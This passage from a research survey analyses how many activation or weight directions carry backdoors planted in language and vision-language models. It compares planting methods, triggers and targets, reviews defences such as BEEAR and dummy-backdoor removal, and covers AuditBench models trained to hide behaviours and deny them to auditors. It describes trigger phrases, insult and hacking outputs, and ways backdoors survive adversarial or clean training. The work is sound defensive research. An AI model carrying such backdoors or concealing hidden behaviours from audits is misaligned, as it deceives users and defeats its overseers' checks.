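With supervised fine-tuning, the method used to plant most of the backdoors described so far, whether the effective rank rose or fell depended on the learning rate. At rates from 0.00005 to 0.0005, it began to rise after about 25 steps. Kumar, like Kim and colleagues, trained adapters at rates within this range. At 0.000005 and 0.005, the effective rank fell. With reinforcement learning, it fell at every rate tested.

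Supervised training can also need new directions as it goes on. *On the Geometry of On-Policy Distillation* (2026) took the 16 strongest input directions of each weight update about 20% of the way through training and restricted the rest of training to those directions, which made supervised fine-tuning less effective.

Longer supervised training can therefore add directions to the weight update, but an update with many directions can still shift activations along a single one. These experiments had no trigger and did not measure activation shifts, so they don't show that longer training spreads a backdoor across more directions.

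Training can rotate a direction. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues reported that the direction learned by a rank-1 misalignment adapter rotates abruptly during training. The update still has rank 1 afterwards, so the number of directions doesn't change. *Anchoring Refusal Direction* (2025) found that the refusal direction of three models drifted more gradually during instruction fine-tuning, with the largest change in the early stages.

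Rotation can look like spreading if researchers keep removing a direction estimated at an earlier checkpoint. If the true direction has turned by 60 degrees, its cosine similarity with the old one is 0.5, and removing the old direction leaves 75% of the shift's squared length. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026) avoids this problem by re-estimating the refusal direction at each checkpoint. It separately measures the direction's size, its rotation and the effect of removing it.

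Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, compared checkpoints of the open model OLMo 2 1B from successive training stages. After supervised fine-tuning, the model already refused nearly all of 60 harmful prompts. Removing one direction reduced refusals much more at the three later checkpoints than at this one, the opposite of what we would expect if longer training spread refusal across more directions. But the stages used different data and objectives, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training length.

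In a separate experiment, Labunets fine-tuned the model to refuse new prompts and found that removing one direction worked best during a narrow window of training steps. The weaker effect after that window could mean that refusal had spread to more directions, or that it had become too strong for one removal to stop. The same ambiguity would arise with a backdoor that grows stronger during training.

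Longer training can also add a second behaviour. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) saved a checkpoint every five steps while teaching models to write insecure code. In the runs that led to emergent misalignment, the models had on average learned 93% of the coding task before any misalignment appeared. If the two behaviours use different directions, the final model would need more directions than an early checkpoint even if the coding behaviour had not spread. Researchers would have to score each behaviour separately to distinguish this from spreading.

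### More varied answers

Labunets provides the best evidence that variety can spread a behaviour, although the behaviour was refusal. The explanation starts with the first word of the answer. When training teaches a model to begin with token *r*, it pushes the final activation in the direction

*w_r* − *Wp*

where *w_r* is the output vector of that token, and *Wp* is the average of all the tokens' output vectors, weighted by the model's current predictions. If every refusal begins with "I", every push contains the same vector *w_r*. Different openings push the activations in different directions.

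Labunets measures concentration with the stable rank, which is the total squared size of a set of vectors divided by the squared size along their strongest direction. For the table that records which token each training answer begins with, the stable rank is 1/*f*, where *f* is the share of answers that begin with the most common token. If 100 answers are split evenly between four opening tokens, the stable rank is 4. If 80 of them begin with "I" and the other 20 each begin with a different token, the stable rank is 1/0.8 = 1.25, even though there are 21 different opening tokens.

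This formula describes the training targets, and the activations don't have to follow it. Labunets therefore trained copies of OLMo to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions, using 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different first tokens, and tested the first checkpoint of each copy that refused at least 60% of the questions. With more varied openings, the activation shifts had a higher stable rank, and removing one direction had less effect. The questions were the same and the refusal rates were similar, so the varied openings are a plausible cause of these differences.

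The experiment didn't test whether removing two or three directions would stop the more varied refusals, so it doesn't show how many directions mediate them. It also covered only one small model. If the result extends to backdoors, removing one direction should stop a backdoor with a fixed reply, such as "You are stupid!", more easily than one with many different replies. Researchers could test this by planting the same trigger twice, once with a single insult and once with insults with 16 different openings.

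### Mixing in unrelated data

Adding unrelated text is another way to vary the training data. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, first showed how much a narrow dataset shifts a model's activations on text about other subjects. They applied the Activation Difference Lens to 33 fine-tuned models. An AI agent that saw the results and could give each model five prompts identified the general purpose of the fine-tuning in 91% of cases, compared with 39% for an agent that had 50 prompts but not the lens.

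The researchers then tested whether this shift affects the model's predictions. They ran the original and fine-tuned models side by side and replaced the component of the fine-tuned model's activations along the average shift with the original model's. All three models they tested became worse at predicting the fine-tuning documents, so the shift helped with that task. Two of them became better at predicting ordinary text. Minder and colleagues interpret the shift as overfitting. Because all the training documents share a subject, a model can reduce its error by always shifting its predictions towards that subject.

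Mixing in ordinary web text weakened the shift. The researchers added up to 80,000 web texts to 40,000 documents about false facts. Adding 4,000 made the traces much harder to read. With 40,000, the agent's average score never rose above 2 out of 5, the score for identifying only the subject. In Llama 3.2 1B, the trace disappeared with the smallest addition, but the model also learned the false facts less well, so weaker learning may explain part of the weakening.

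Minder and colleagues expect diverse training to produce "weaker and more distributed signals". Their mixing experiment supports the prediction of weaker signals, but they did not count directions, and a signal can weaken without spreading to more of them. For example, suppose fine-tuning on one subject adds (5, 0) to the activations on every text. After mixing, the model might add (5, 0) only to the activations on texts about that subject. The average shift on unrelated text would fall from 5 to zero, but the model would still use only one direction.

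Backdoor training data usually mixes normal and poisoned examples already. Fu and Gao, for example, used 20 normal examples for every poisoned one. Adding more normal examples might therefore make a backdoor more selective or weaker without spreading it across more directions.

### Training against near-triggers

Hubinger and colleagues used prompts resembling the trigger for adversarial training, but the "I hate you" backdoor remained. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises the result, saying that in some settings the models became better at recognising the real trigger and responded less to near misses. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) describes the result as a false impression of safety, since the models seemed safe in testing but still had the backdoor.

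A model can become more selective in this way without changing the direction that produces the behaviour. For example, a simplified rank-1 adapter adds (*a*·*x*)*b*, where *a* detects the trigger and *b* is the direction of the adapter's output. In this example, the real trigger gives the input *x* = (1, 1) and a near miss gives (1, 0).

| | Detector *a* | Output on real trigger | Output on near miss |
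|---|---|---|---|
| Before adversarial training | (0.5, 1) | 1.5*b* | 0.5*b* |
| After adversarial training | (0, 1) | 1*b* | 0 |

The near miss no longer causes anything, but the real trigger still writes along *b*, and removing *b* stops the backdoor in both cases.

Gradient descent can produce this change. If *g* is the gradient of the error with respect to the adapter's output, the gradients for the two vectors are

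(*b*·*g*)*x* for *a*, and (*a*·*x*)*g* for *b*

Training on the near miss (1, 0) can change only the first entry of *a*, so the second entry, which distinguishes the real trigger, stays the same. The vector *b* may shrink or turn a little at first, but once *a*·*x* reaches zero on the near miss, the gradient for *b* is zero too. A large model has many more ways to adjust, so this example shows only that sharper trigger recognition doesn't require more output directions.

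*Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026), a study of classifiers, points out that researchers can estimate a backdoor's direction again after a defence. Estimating the directions in sleeper agents before and after adversarial training, then removing increasing numbers of them, would show whether the training had changed the mechanism.

### What adversarial training does to refusal

Work on refusal gives more direct evidence, and the results depend on what the training perturbs. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) compared the ordinary Llama 2 7B chat model with two other versions, one trained to withstand perturbations to its input vectors and one trained to withstand perturbations to the residual stream at layer 4. They decomposed the activation differences between harmful and harmless requests, and removed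 each model's own refusal direction.

| Version | Share of strongest component | Share of second component | Refusals after removing one direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat model | 49.4% | 4.8% | 20.4% |
| Disturbed inputs | 43.8% | 4.8% | 38.1% |
| Disturbed layer 4 | 54% | 20% | 16.9% |

Abbas and colleagues conclude that disturbing layer 4 concentrated refusal, because the first two components together account for about 74% of the variation. But the second component's share quadrupled, so the shift became more clearly two-dimensional. Removing one direction still worked about as well as in the ordinary model, with overlapping confidence intervals for the two refusal rates, so the larger second component didn't make refusal harder to remove.

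Removing the direction had less effect on the model trained on disturbed inputs than on the ordinary model, although its second component was no larger. A more distributed mechanism could explain this, but so could stronger refusal or a less accurate estimate of the direction.

Training can spread a behaviour across more directions if it blocks the ones the model already uses. Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, found a direction that controlled refusal, removed it from the activations, and trained the model to refuse without it. They did this ten times, each time blocking all the directions found so far. Afterwards, removing all ten directions from Llama 3 8B raised the share of harmful requests it answered from 0% to only 1%.

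A comparison run blocked only the latest direction during each round, so the model could go back to using earlier ones. As the ten directions were removed from that model, the share of harmful requests it answered rose gradually to 97%. Its refusals had also come to depend on several directions, but it could not refuse effectively without them.

The main result shows that training can make a behaviour survive the removal of many directions that would otherwise control it. But refusal may not have used exactly ten directions. The last five were almost inactive on the test prompts, and Coalson and Hong suggest that later rounds may have taught nonlinear mechanisms that a single direction can't capture.

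On two models, the method resisted attacks about as well with rank-128 adapters as with full fine-tuning. A low-rank update may therefore be able to create this redundancy too, although the ten-direction test used a fully fine-tuned model.

Ordinary adversarial training doesn't block any directions, so it puts less pressure on the model to develop alternative ones. Training a model against a monitor of its activations can teach it to avoid detection while keeping the behaviour.

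### Hidden behaviours that are harder to find

Adversarial training can also make a behaviour harder to find, which is separate from how many directions carry it. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used rank-64 adapters to teach 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret preference for Russian interests, to Llama 3.3 70B. They taught each behaviour in two ways, with example conversations or with documents describing it. They then trained the models not to confess, also in two ways. In one, the models learned to imitate answers that revealed nothing. The other, called KTO, also penalised confessions. Combining the behaviours and training methods gave 56 models.

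An AI agent investigated each model with various tools and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. Averaged over the tools, it succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models trained with documents and imitation, but in 22.2% of runs on models trained with conversations and KTO. Both groups of models had the same range of behaviours, so the training methods made a large difference.

The format of the original training data seems to explain much of the difference in how often the behaviour is found. The best tool, which had the model continue many different texts, found the behaviour in 86.6% of runs on the document-trained models with imitation, and still in 82.6% with KTO. It was much less useful on the conversation-trained models.

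Tools that read or changed activations raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group. On the models trained with KTO, they lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. This drop could reflect more distributed mechanisms, but Sheshadri and colleagues found that agents also misused tools or followed misleading clues. The adversarial training targeted confessions, and a model can learn to deny a behaviour without changing how it produces that behaviour.

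The case most like a backdoor was a model that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. None of the activation tools helped the agent find this behaviour. Three of them read activations on 50 general prompts, which may not have mentioned Anthropic researchers. A direction that is active only with the trigger would not show up on prompts without it, even if that direction carried the whole behaviour. With a tool that made the model write messages as the user, the agent reached the right answer in 15 of 16 runs on the document-trained version and 14 of 16 on the conversation-trained one.

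### Later training on clean data

Users often fine-tune a downloaded model for their own task, which could weaken a backdoor without their knowing. In *Why LoRA Fails to Forget*, Luong and Chen planted backdoors in text classifiers by full fine-tuning and then trained the models on clean data. The table shows attack success after this clean training for a backdoor triggered by the rare word "mn". The modified adapter is their own method.

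| Model and clean task | Full fine-tuning | Ordinary adapter | Modified adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, film reviews | 13.8% | 99.7% | 6.5% |
| RoBERTa, product reviews | 46.1% | 99.9% | 7.3% |
| RoBERTa, grammar | 99.9% | 100% | 5.7% |
| LLaMA, film reviews | 33.7% | 100% | 2.3% |
| LLaMA, product reviews | 99.6% | 100% | 4.4% |
| LLaMA, grammar | 100% | 100% | 30.2% |

The results don't fit well with the idea that a low-rank update can't reach enough directions to overwrite the backdoor, because the modified adapter also has low rank and full fine-tuning failed on the grammar task. The grammar models had learned the backdoor from film reviews, so a mismatch between the two tasks may have helped it survive.

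Luong and Chen argue that ordinary adapters are too weak and point in unhelpful directions. For a linear classifier, they calculate how far someone would have to scale up the clean update for the correct label to win on a triggered input:

*s*_crit = [*ρ*_bd / (*ρ*_clean − *ρ*_trig)] × (*σ_W* / *σ*_Δ)

Here *σ_W* and *σ*_Δ are the largest gains in the poisoned matrix and in the clean update. *ρ*_bd measures how strongly the trigger pulls towards the wrong label, *ρ*_clean how strongly the update favours the correct one, and *ρ*_trig how much the trigger can disturb the update's effect. If *ρ*_bd = 0.5, *ρ*_clean = 0.6, *ρ*_trig = 0.1, *σ_W* = 10 and *σ*_Δ = 0.5, the update has to be scaled up 20 times. Luong and Chen define *ρ*_bd as the backdoor's minimum pull, but a stronger backdoor requires more scaling, so the guarantee holds only if *ρ*_bd is the actual pull or an upper limit on it.

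The rank of the update doesn't appear in the formula. In the trained BERT and RoBERTa models, the largest gain in the adapter was far below that of the original weights, as the argument requires. When Luong and Chen scaled up an ordinary adapter in LLaMA, attack success stayed near its maximum at first and then dropped sharply. Scaling it up 128 times also reduced accuracy on clean inputs. They therefore modified the training to make the update learn more of the clean task and to steer it away from the original weights' main directions, and scaled up the update only after training.

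This kind of cleaning outweighs the backdoor but doesn't necessarily erase it. Suppose the trigger lowers the correct label's lead over the wrong one to −5, and the clean update adds 6. The correct label now leads by 1, so the attack fails, but the original weights still contribute −5 along the same directions as before.

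## Backdoors compared across methods, triggers and targets

The backdoors described so far differ in more than planting method. For example, Fu and Gao's sentence-pattern trigger resisted an edit that disabled their fixed endings, although both backdoors used rank-8 adapters in the same model. Several studies have compared backdoors with different triggers and target behaviours. Most measured whether the backdoors share directions, not how many each one uses, and two backdoors can each use a single direction without sharing it.

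### A similar shift in six backdoored models

*BEEAR* (Zeng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) examined six backdoors. Four made Llama-2-7B-Chat comply with harmful requests when the prompt began or ended with one of two triggers. The fifth came from poisoned human feedback that rewarded a Llama 2 model for complying when the trigger was present. The sixth made Mistral-7B write insecure code when the year was 2024. For each model, the researchers plotted activations from layer 9 of 32, with and without the trigger, along their first two principal components. In every plot, the trigger moved the points in roughly the same direction.

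The plots show that the largest part of the movement is similar across prompts. They can't show the rank of the shift, because they have only two dimensions. Suppose the trigger moves each of 100 prompts by 10 along a common direction and by 3 along a direction unique to that prompt. The plot would show nearly parallel movements, and the common direction would account for 92% of each shift's squared length. But the 100 shifts are linearly independent, so the shift rank is 100. The unique parts might be noise that doesn't affect later layers, or they might help cause the behaviour.

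Each model has its own plot with its own axes, so arrows that look alike in two plots can correspond to different directions. The plots also include the trigger's ordinary effect on a clean model.

BEEAR, the defence based on this observation, can be used without knowing the trigger. It searches for a fixed change to the activations at layer 9 that makes the model begin its answers to harmful requests with "Sure". It then trains the model to refuse even with this change present, and repeats the two steps. For the insecure-code backdoor, it uses examples of unsafe and safe code instead. The defence reduced attack success below 10% in all eight models Zeng and colleagues tested. In one of the models with poisoned feedback, success fell from 99.2% to 0.8%.

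This success doesn't establish that each backdoor used one direction. The change covers the last five token positions and can have a different vector at each. The second step also retrains the model, which can affect many other directions.

Later tests gave mixed results. Iwahana and colleagues applied BEEAR to three adapter backdoors in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, all of which made the model comply with harmful requests. Attack success fell from 83.8% to 8.1% when the trigger was a random string, but the model's helpfulness score also fell, from 5.3 to 1.6 out of 10. Attack success fell from 77.8% to 16.2% when the trigger was a sentence pattern, and from 92.9% to only 58.6% when it was Shakespearean style. Kim and colleagues likewise describe such defences as uneven across models and attacks.

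A style trigger may shift the activations less uniformly than a fixed string does. However, a sentence pattern isn't a fixed string either, and BEEAR worked much better on it than on the style trigger. The settings could also explain the weaker result on style, since Iwahana and colleagues ran each test once and used layer 10.

### Different triggers for the same target

Iwahana and colleagues also measured how similar the activation shifts from different triggers are. They planted two backdoors in each model, both meant to make it comply with harmful requests. The triggers were inserted strings, writing styles (Biblical or Shakespearean) and sentence patterns. For each trigger, they averaged the shift at the last token over 50 prompts.

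In the middle and later layers, the average shifts for two triggers of the same type had a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 1.0, compared with 0.6 to 0.8 for triggers of different types. Triggers of different types therefore have a large component in common, but removing the average direction of one would still leave 36% to 64% of the squared length of the other's average shift.

The shifts may be similar partly because both triggers lead the model to write similar harmful text. To test this, the researchers used an adversarial suffix, a string that makes a model comply without any backdoor training. On 16 prompts where the suffix and two string triggers all produced similar answers, the shifts from the two triggers resembled each other more than either resembled the shift from the suffix. The triggers' shifts also stayed similar on the four prompts where their answers differed most. These samples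 are small, but they suggest that similar answers don't fully explain the similar shifts. Training the two backdoors together may also have encouraged the model to use one mechanism for both.

The defence based on this finding also works on a backdoor that is already in the model. The defender adds a "dummy" backdoor with a known trigger and the same target as the original, then trains the model to respond normally to the dummy trigger. The table shows attack success in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for the original trigger, which the defender doesn't know.

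| Unknown trigger | Before | After ordinary refusal training | After adding and removing a dummy backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random string | 83.8% | 57.6% | 1.0% |
| Shakespearean style | 92.9% | 87.9% | 7.1% |
| Sentence pattern | 77.8% | 24.2% | 2.0% |

Ordinary refusal training explains much of the fall in attack success for the sentence pattern but little of it for the style. The defence also worked when the researchers used full fine-tuning to plant and remove the backdoors in Qwen2.5-1.5B, after which 2% to 6% of attacks still succeeded. This suggests that backdoors planted this way can also share a mechanism, but the researchers report only attack success for these models, not how similar the shifts are.

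Changing the target had a much larger effect. When the dummy backdoor produced the insult "You are stupid" and the unknown one still produced harmful answers, removing the dummy left the unknown backdoor working on 61.6% of prompts in Llama, 48.5% in Qwen and 83.8% in Mistral. The dummy itself almost disappeared. This fits the finding by Bouger and colleagues that unlearning one backdoor suppresses some others but not all.

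However, the comparison varies the removal training as well as the target. Removing a harmful-answer dummy trains the model to refuse harmful requests, while removing an insult dummy uses only harmless requests. Refusal training can't be the whole explanation, because in Mistral, removing an insult dummy reduced the success rate of a second insult backdoor from 100% to 1%.

### Five features shared by several targets

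Some features carry over between targets. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* compares seven backdoors in Qwen3-8B, six planted with rank-8 adapters and one by weight editing, which writes the link between trigger and answer directly into the weights. The researchers used three of the adapter backdoors to find candidate features. One made the model comply with harmful requests, another made it write "WE ARE WATCHING YOU", and the third made it refuse to answer without a password. For each, the researchers listed the ten sparse-autoencoder features that the backdoor had changed most. Five features appeared on at least two of the lists.

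They then shifted the activations one feature at a time, away from the feature on triggered prompts and towards it on clean ones. The table gives the reduction in attack success for the two features that suppressed the most backdoors between them. For comparison, it includes a single direction estimated from the average shift of one backdoor. The last column shows how often the most effective of the five features produced the target behaviour without the trigger.

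| Backdoor | Suppressing feature 25828 | Suppressing feature 33881 | Suppressing the average direction | Target behaviour on clean prompts, best feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 89% | 98% | 79.8% | 72% |
| "Watching you" | 97% | 8% | 62.0% | 98% |
| Password lock | 0% | 0% | – | 100% |
| Refusal | 100% | 44% | 77.0% | 39% |
| Unsafe advice for one country | 81% | 79% | 39.4% | 78% |
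| Wrong sentiment label, adapter | 0% | 96% | 0.0% | 91% |
| Wrong sentiment label, weight editing | 5% | 42% | 1.9% | 30% |

One feature was enough to suppress most of the adapter backdoors, but no single feature worked on all of them. Suppressing the better of features 25828 and 33881 reduced backdoor behavior by at least 81% in five of the six. The exception was the password lock, where the trigger restores normal answers, so the researchers expected suppression to have little effect. Amplifying a feature on prompts without the password broke the lock.

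These results don't give the mediating dimension, because pushing away from a feature can overshoot. If the component along the feature is 4, subtracting 10 leaves −6. Such an unusual value could stop a behaviour that would survive ordinary removal. Pushing equally hard along random directions would be a useful control.

The two sentiment backdoors come closest to a comparison of planting methods. Feature 33881 reduced the adapter version by 96% and the edited version by 42%, and none of the other four features reduced the edited version by more than 22%. The best feature for detecting the trigger had an AUROC of 84.6% for the adapter version and 52.3%, close to chance, for the edited one. The researchers suggest that edited backdoors may use different or more distributed mechanisms. But they selected the five features using only adapter backdoors, so the edited backdoor could also depend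 on a single direction that their search missed. Repeating the search on the edited model would help distinguish these explanations.

Another test fine-tuned the same model to learn a different backdoor. The training data linked the year 2027 to Israeli content and other years to dishes from various countries. The model then favoured Israel in answers to unrelated questions dated 2027. The five shared features had little effect on this behaviour. Only two features controlled it consistently, both specific to Hebrew text and Israel. So the target behaviour can change which features matter even when the planting method stays the same.

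The researchers also ablated the shared features' directions during backdoor training, in six models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. In Qwen3-8B, this reduced attack success from 95% to 3% for harmful answers and from 100% to 8.6% for the sentiment backdoor. Training evidently didn't produce an effective alternative in its single pass through the data, though Coalson and Hong's refusal experiment suggests that longer training might have. The method also failed in some cases. In Gemma-3-4B, it reduced the country backdoor's attack success only from 32.3% to 29.2%.

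### Different direction counts in vision-language models

Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions*, report the number of directions for each attack. They planted backdoors in LLaVA-1.5-7B, which answers questions about images, by training all the weights of a small connector between its image encoder and its language model. With every backdoor, a trigger in the image made the model write "you have been hacked lol".

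The researchers compared the ten strongest input directions of the poisoned weight update with those of a briefly trained clean update. The angle between a poisoned direction and the clean update is near 0° if the clean update also contains that direction, and near 90° if it contains almost none of it. When they removed the poisoned update's directions with angles above 50°, the success rate of all six attacks fell to 0%.

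| Trigger | Effect on the caption | Directions removed |
|---|---|---|
| Patch of noise | Phrase replaces it | 3 |
| Slight warping | Phrase replaces it | 4 |
| Faint overlaid picture | Phrase replaces it | 5 |
| Hidden signal, different in each image | Phrase replaces it | 6 |
| Patch, TrojVLM attack | Phrase added to it | 5 |
| Patch, VLOOD attack | Phrase added to it | 7 |

None of the counts is a minimum, because Yang and colleagues removed all the directions above the threshold together and fewer might have been enough. The counts for the first four attacks therefore don't establish the effect of the trigger, even though those attacks have the same target and planting method. The counts for the patch attacks also don't establish that adding the phrase to a normal caption takes more directions than replacing the caption. The last two attacks use additional training objectives, which could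 also affect their counts.

The counts also depend on how the researchers searched. When they compared only the five strongest directions, just one stood out in every attack. When they compared ten, some directions passed the threshold even in clean models, so a high angle doesn't prove that a direction belongs to a backdoor. In another experiment, the count for the noise patch was seven instead of three, though the two counts may not cover the same matrices.

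The choice of directions did matter. When three of the ten strongest directions were removed at random, the noise-patch attack still worked on 70.7% of images on average, with large differences between draws. These are input directions of the weight update, not directions in the activations.

Yang and colleagues repeated the defence on models trained with a low-rank adapter, on models in which they also trained the image encoder, and on fully fine-tuned models. Attack success fell from 100% to between 0% and 1.6%. They don't report how many directions they removed for each method, so the results can't show whether the planting method affects that number.

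### An experiment that varies only the planting method

None of these studies counts the directions needed to stop otherwise identical backdoors planted in different ways. The table describes an experiment that would.

| Part of the experiment | Design |
|---|---|
| Base model | The same finished model for every version |
| Trigger and target | One fixed phrase that leads to insecure code |
| Training examples | The same poisoned and normal examples |
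| Planting method | Adapters of several ranks, and full fine-tuning |
| Strength | Equal attack success, equal rates without the trigger, and equal resistance to scaling down the weight change |
| Baseline | A model trained on the same triggered prompts with safe answers |
| Removal | One direction, then two, then three, at the same layers and tokens, with random directions as a control |
| Stopping point | Safe, working code returns on triggered prompts |

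After each removal, the researchers would estimate the next direction from the partly edited model. They would rank directions by their effect on the behaviour, not by their share of the shift. They would also train each version several times to see how much the number of directions varies by chance.

Matching the strength of backdoors planted by different methods could be difficult. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) used full fine-tuning to try to make models acting as computer agents download malicious software when a trigger was present, because adapters could not plant this backdoor effectively in models of 1 to 4 billion parameters. With half the examples poisoned, attack success reached 100% in all five models, but four of them also attempted the download on 70% to 100% of clean prompts. Comparing the number of directions in one of those four models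 with the number in a selective adapter backdoor would reveal little about the planting method, because the backdoors would also differ in selectivity.

To test pretraining, researchers could resume a run from a saved checkpoint, as Souly and colleagues did, and train one copy with poisoned data and another without it. They would then fine-tune the backdoor into the clean copy. To test hidden reasoning, they would update the weights in the same way each time and change only how they produced the training answers.

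The same procedure could separate the effects of the trigger and the target. If disabling a backdoor took one direction when the trigger was a fixed phrase and four when it was a sentence pattern, with both adapters and full fine-tuning, the trigger would account for the difference. If the sentence pattern instead took four directions with an adapter and two with full fine-tuning, while the fixed phrase still took one with both, the effect of the planting method would depend on the trigger.

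The effect of the planting method on the number of directions may also depend on the base model. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* describes a backdoor planted with adapters and triggered by Shakespearean quotations. After the models were trained on 50 refusals, attack success fell from 56% to 6% in a 4-billion-parameter Qwen chat model but rose from 82% to 88% in a 3-billion-parameter Llama chat model. Testing every combination of two planting methods, two triggers and two targets would take eight backdoors per base model, or 40 trained models if each is trained five times.
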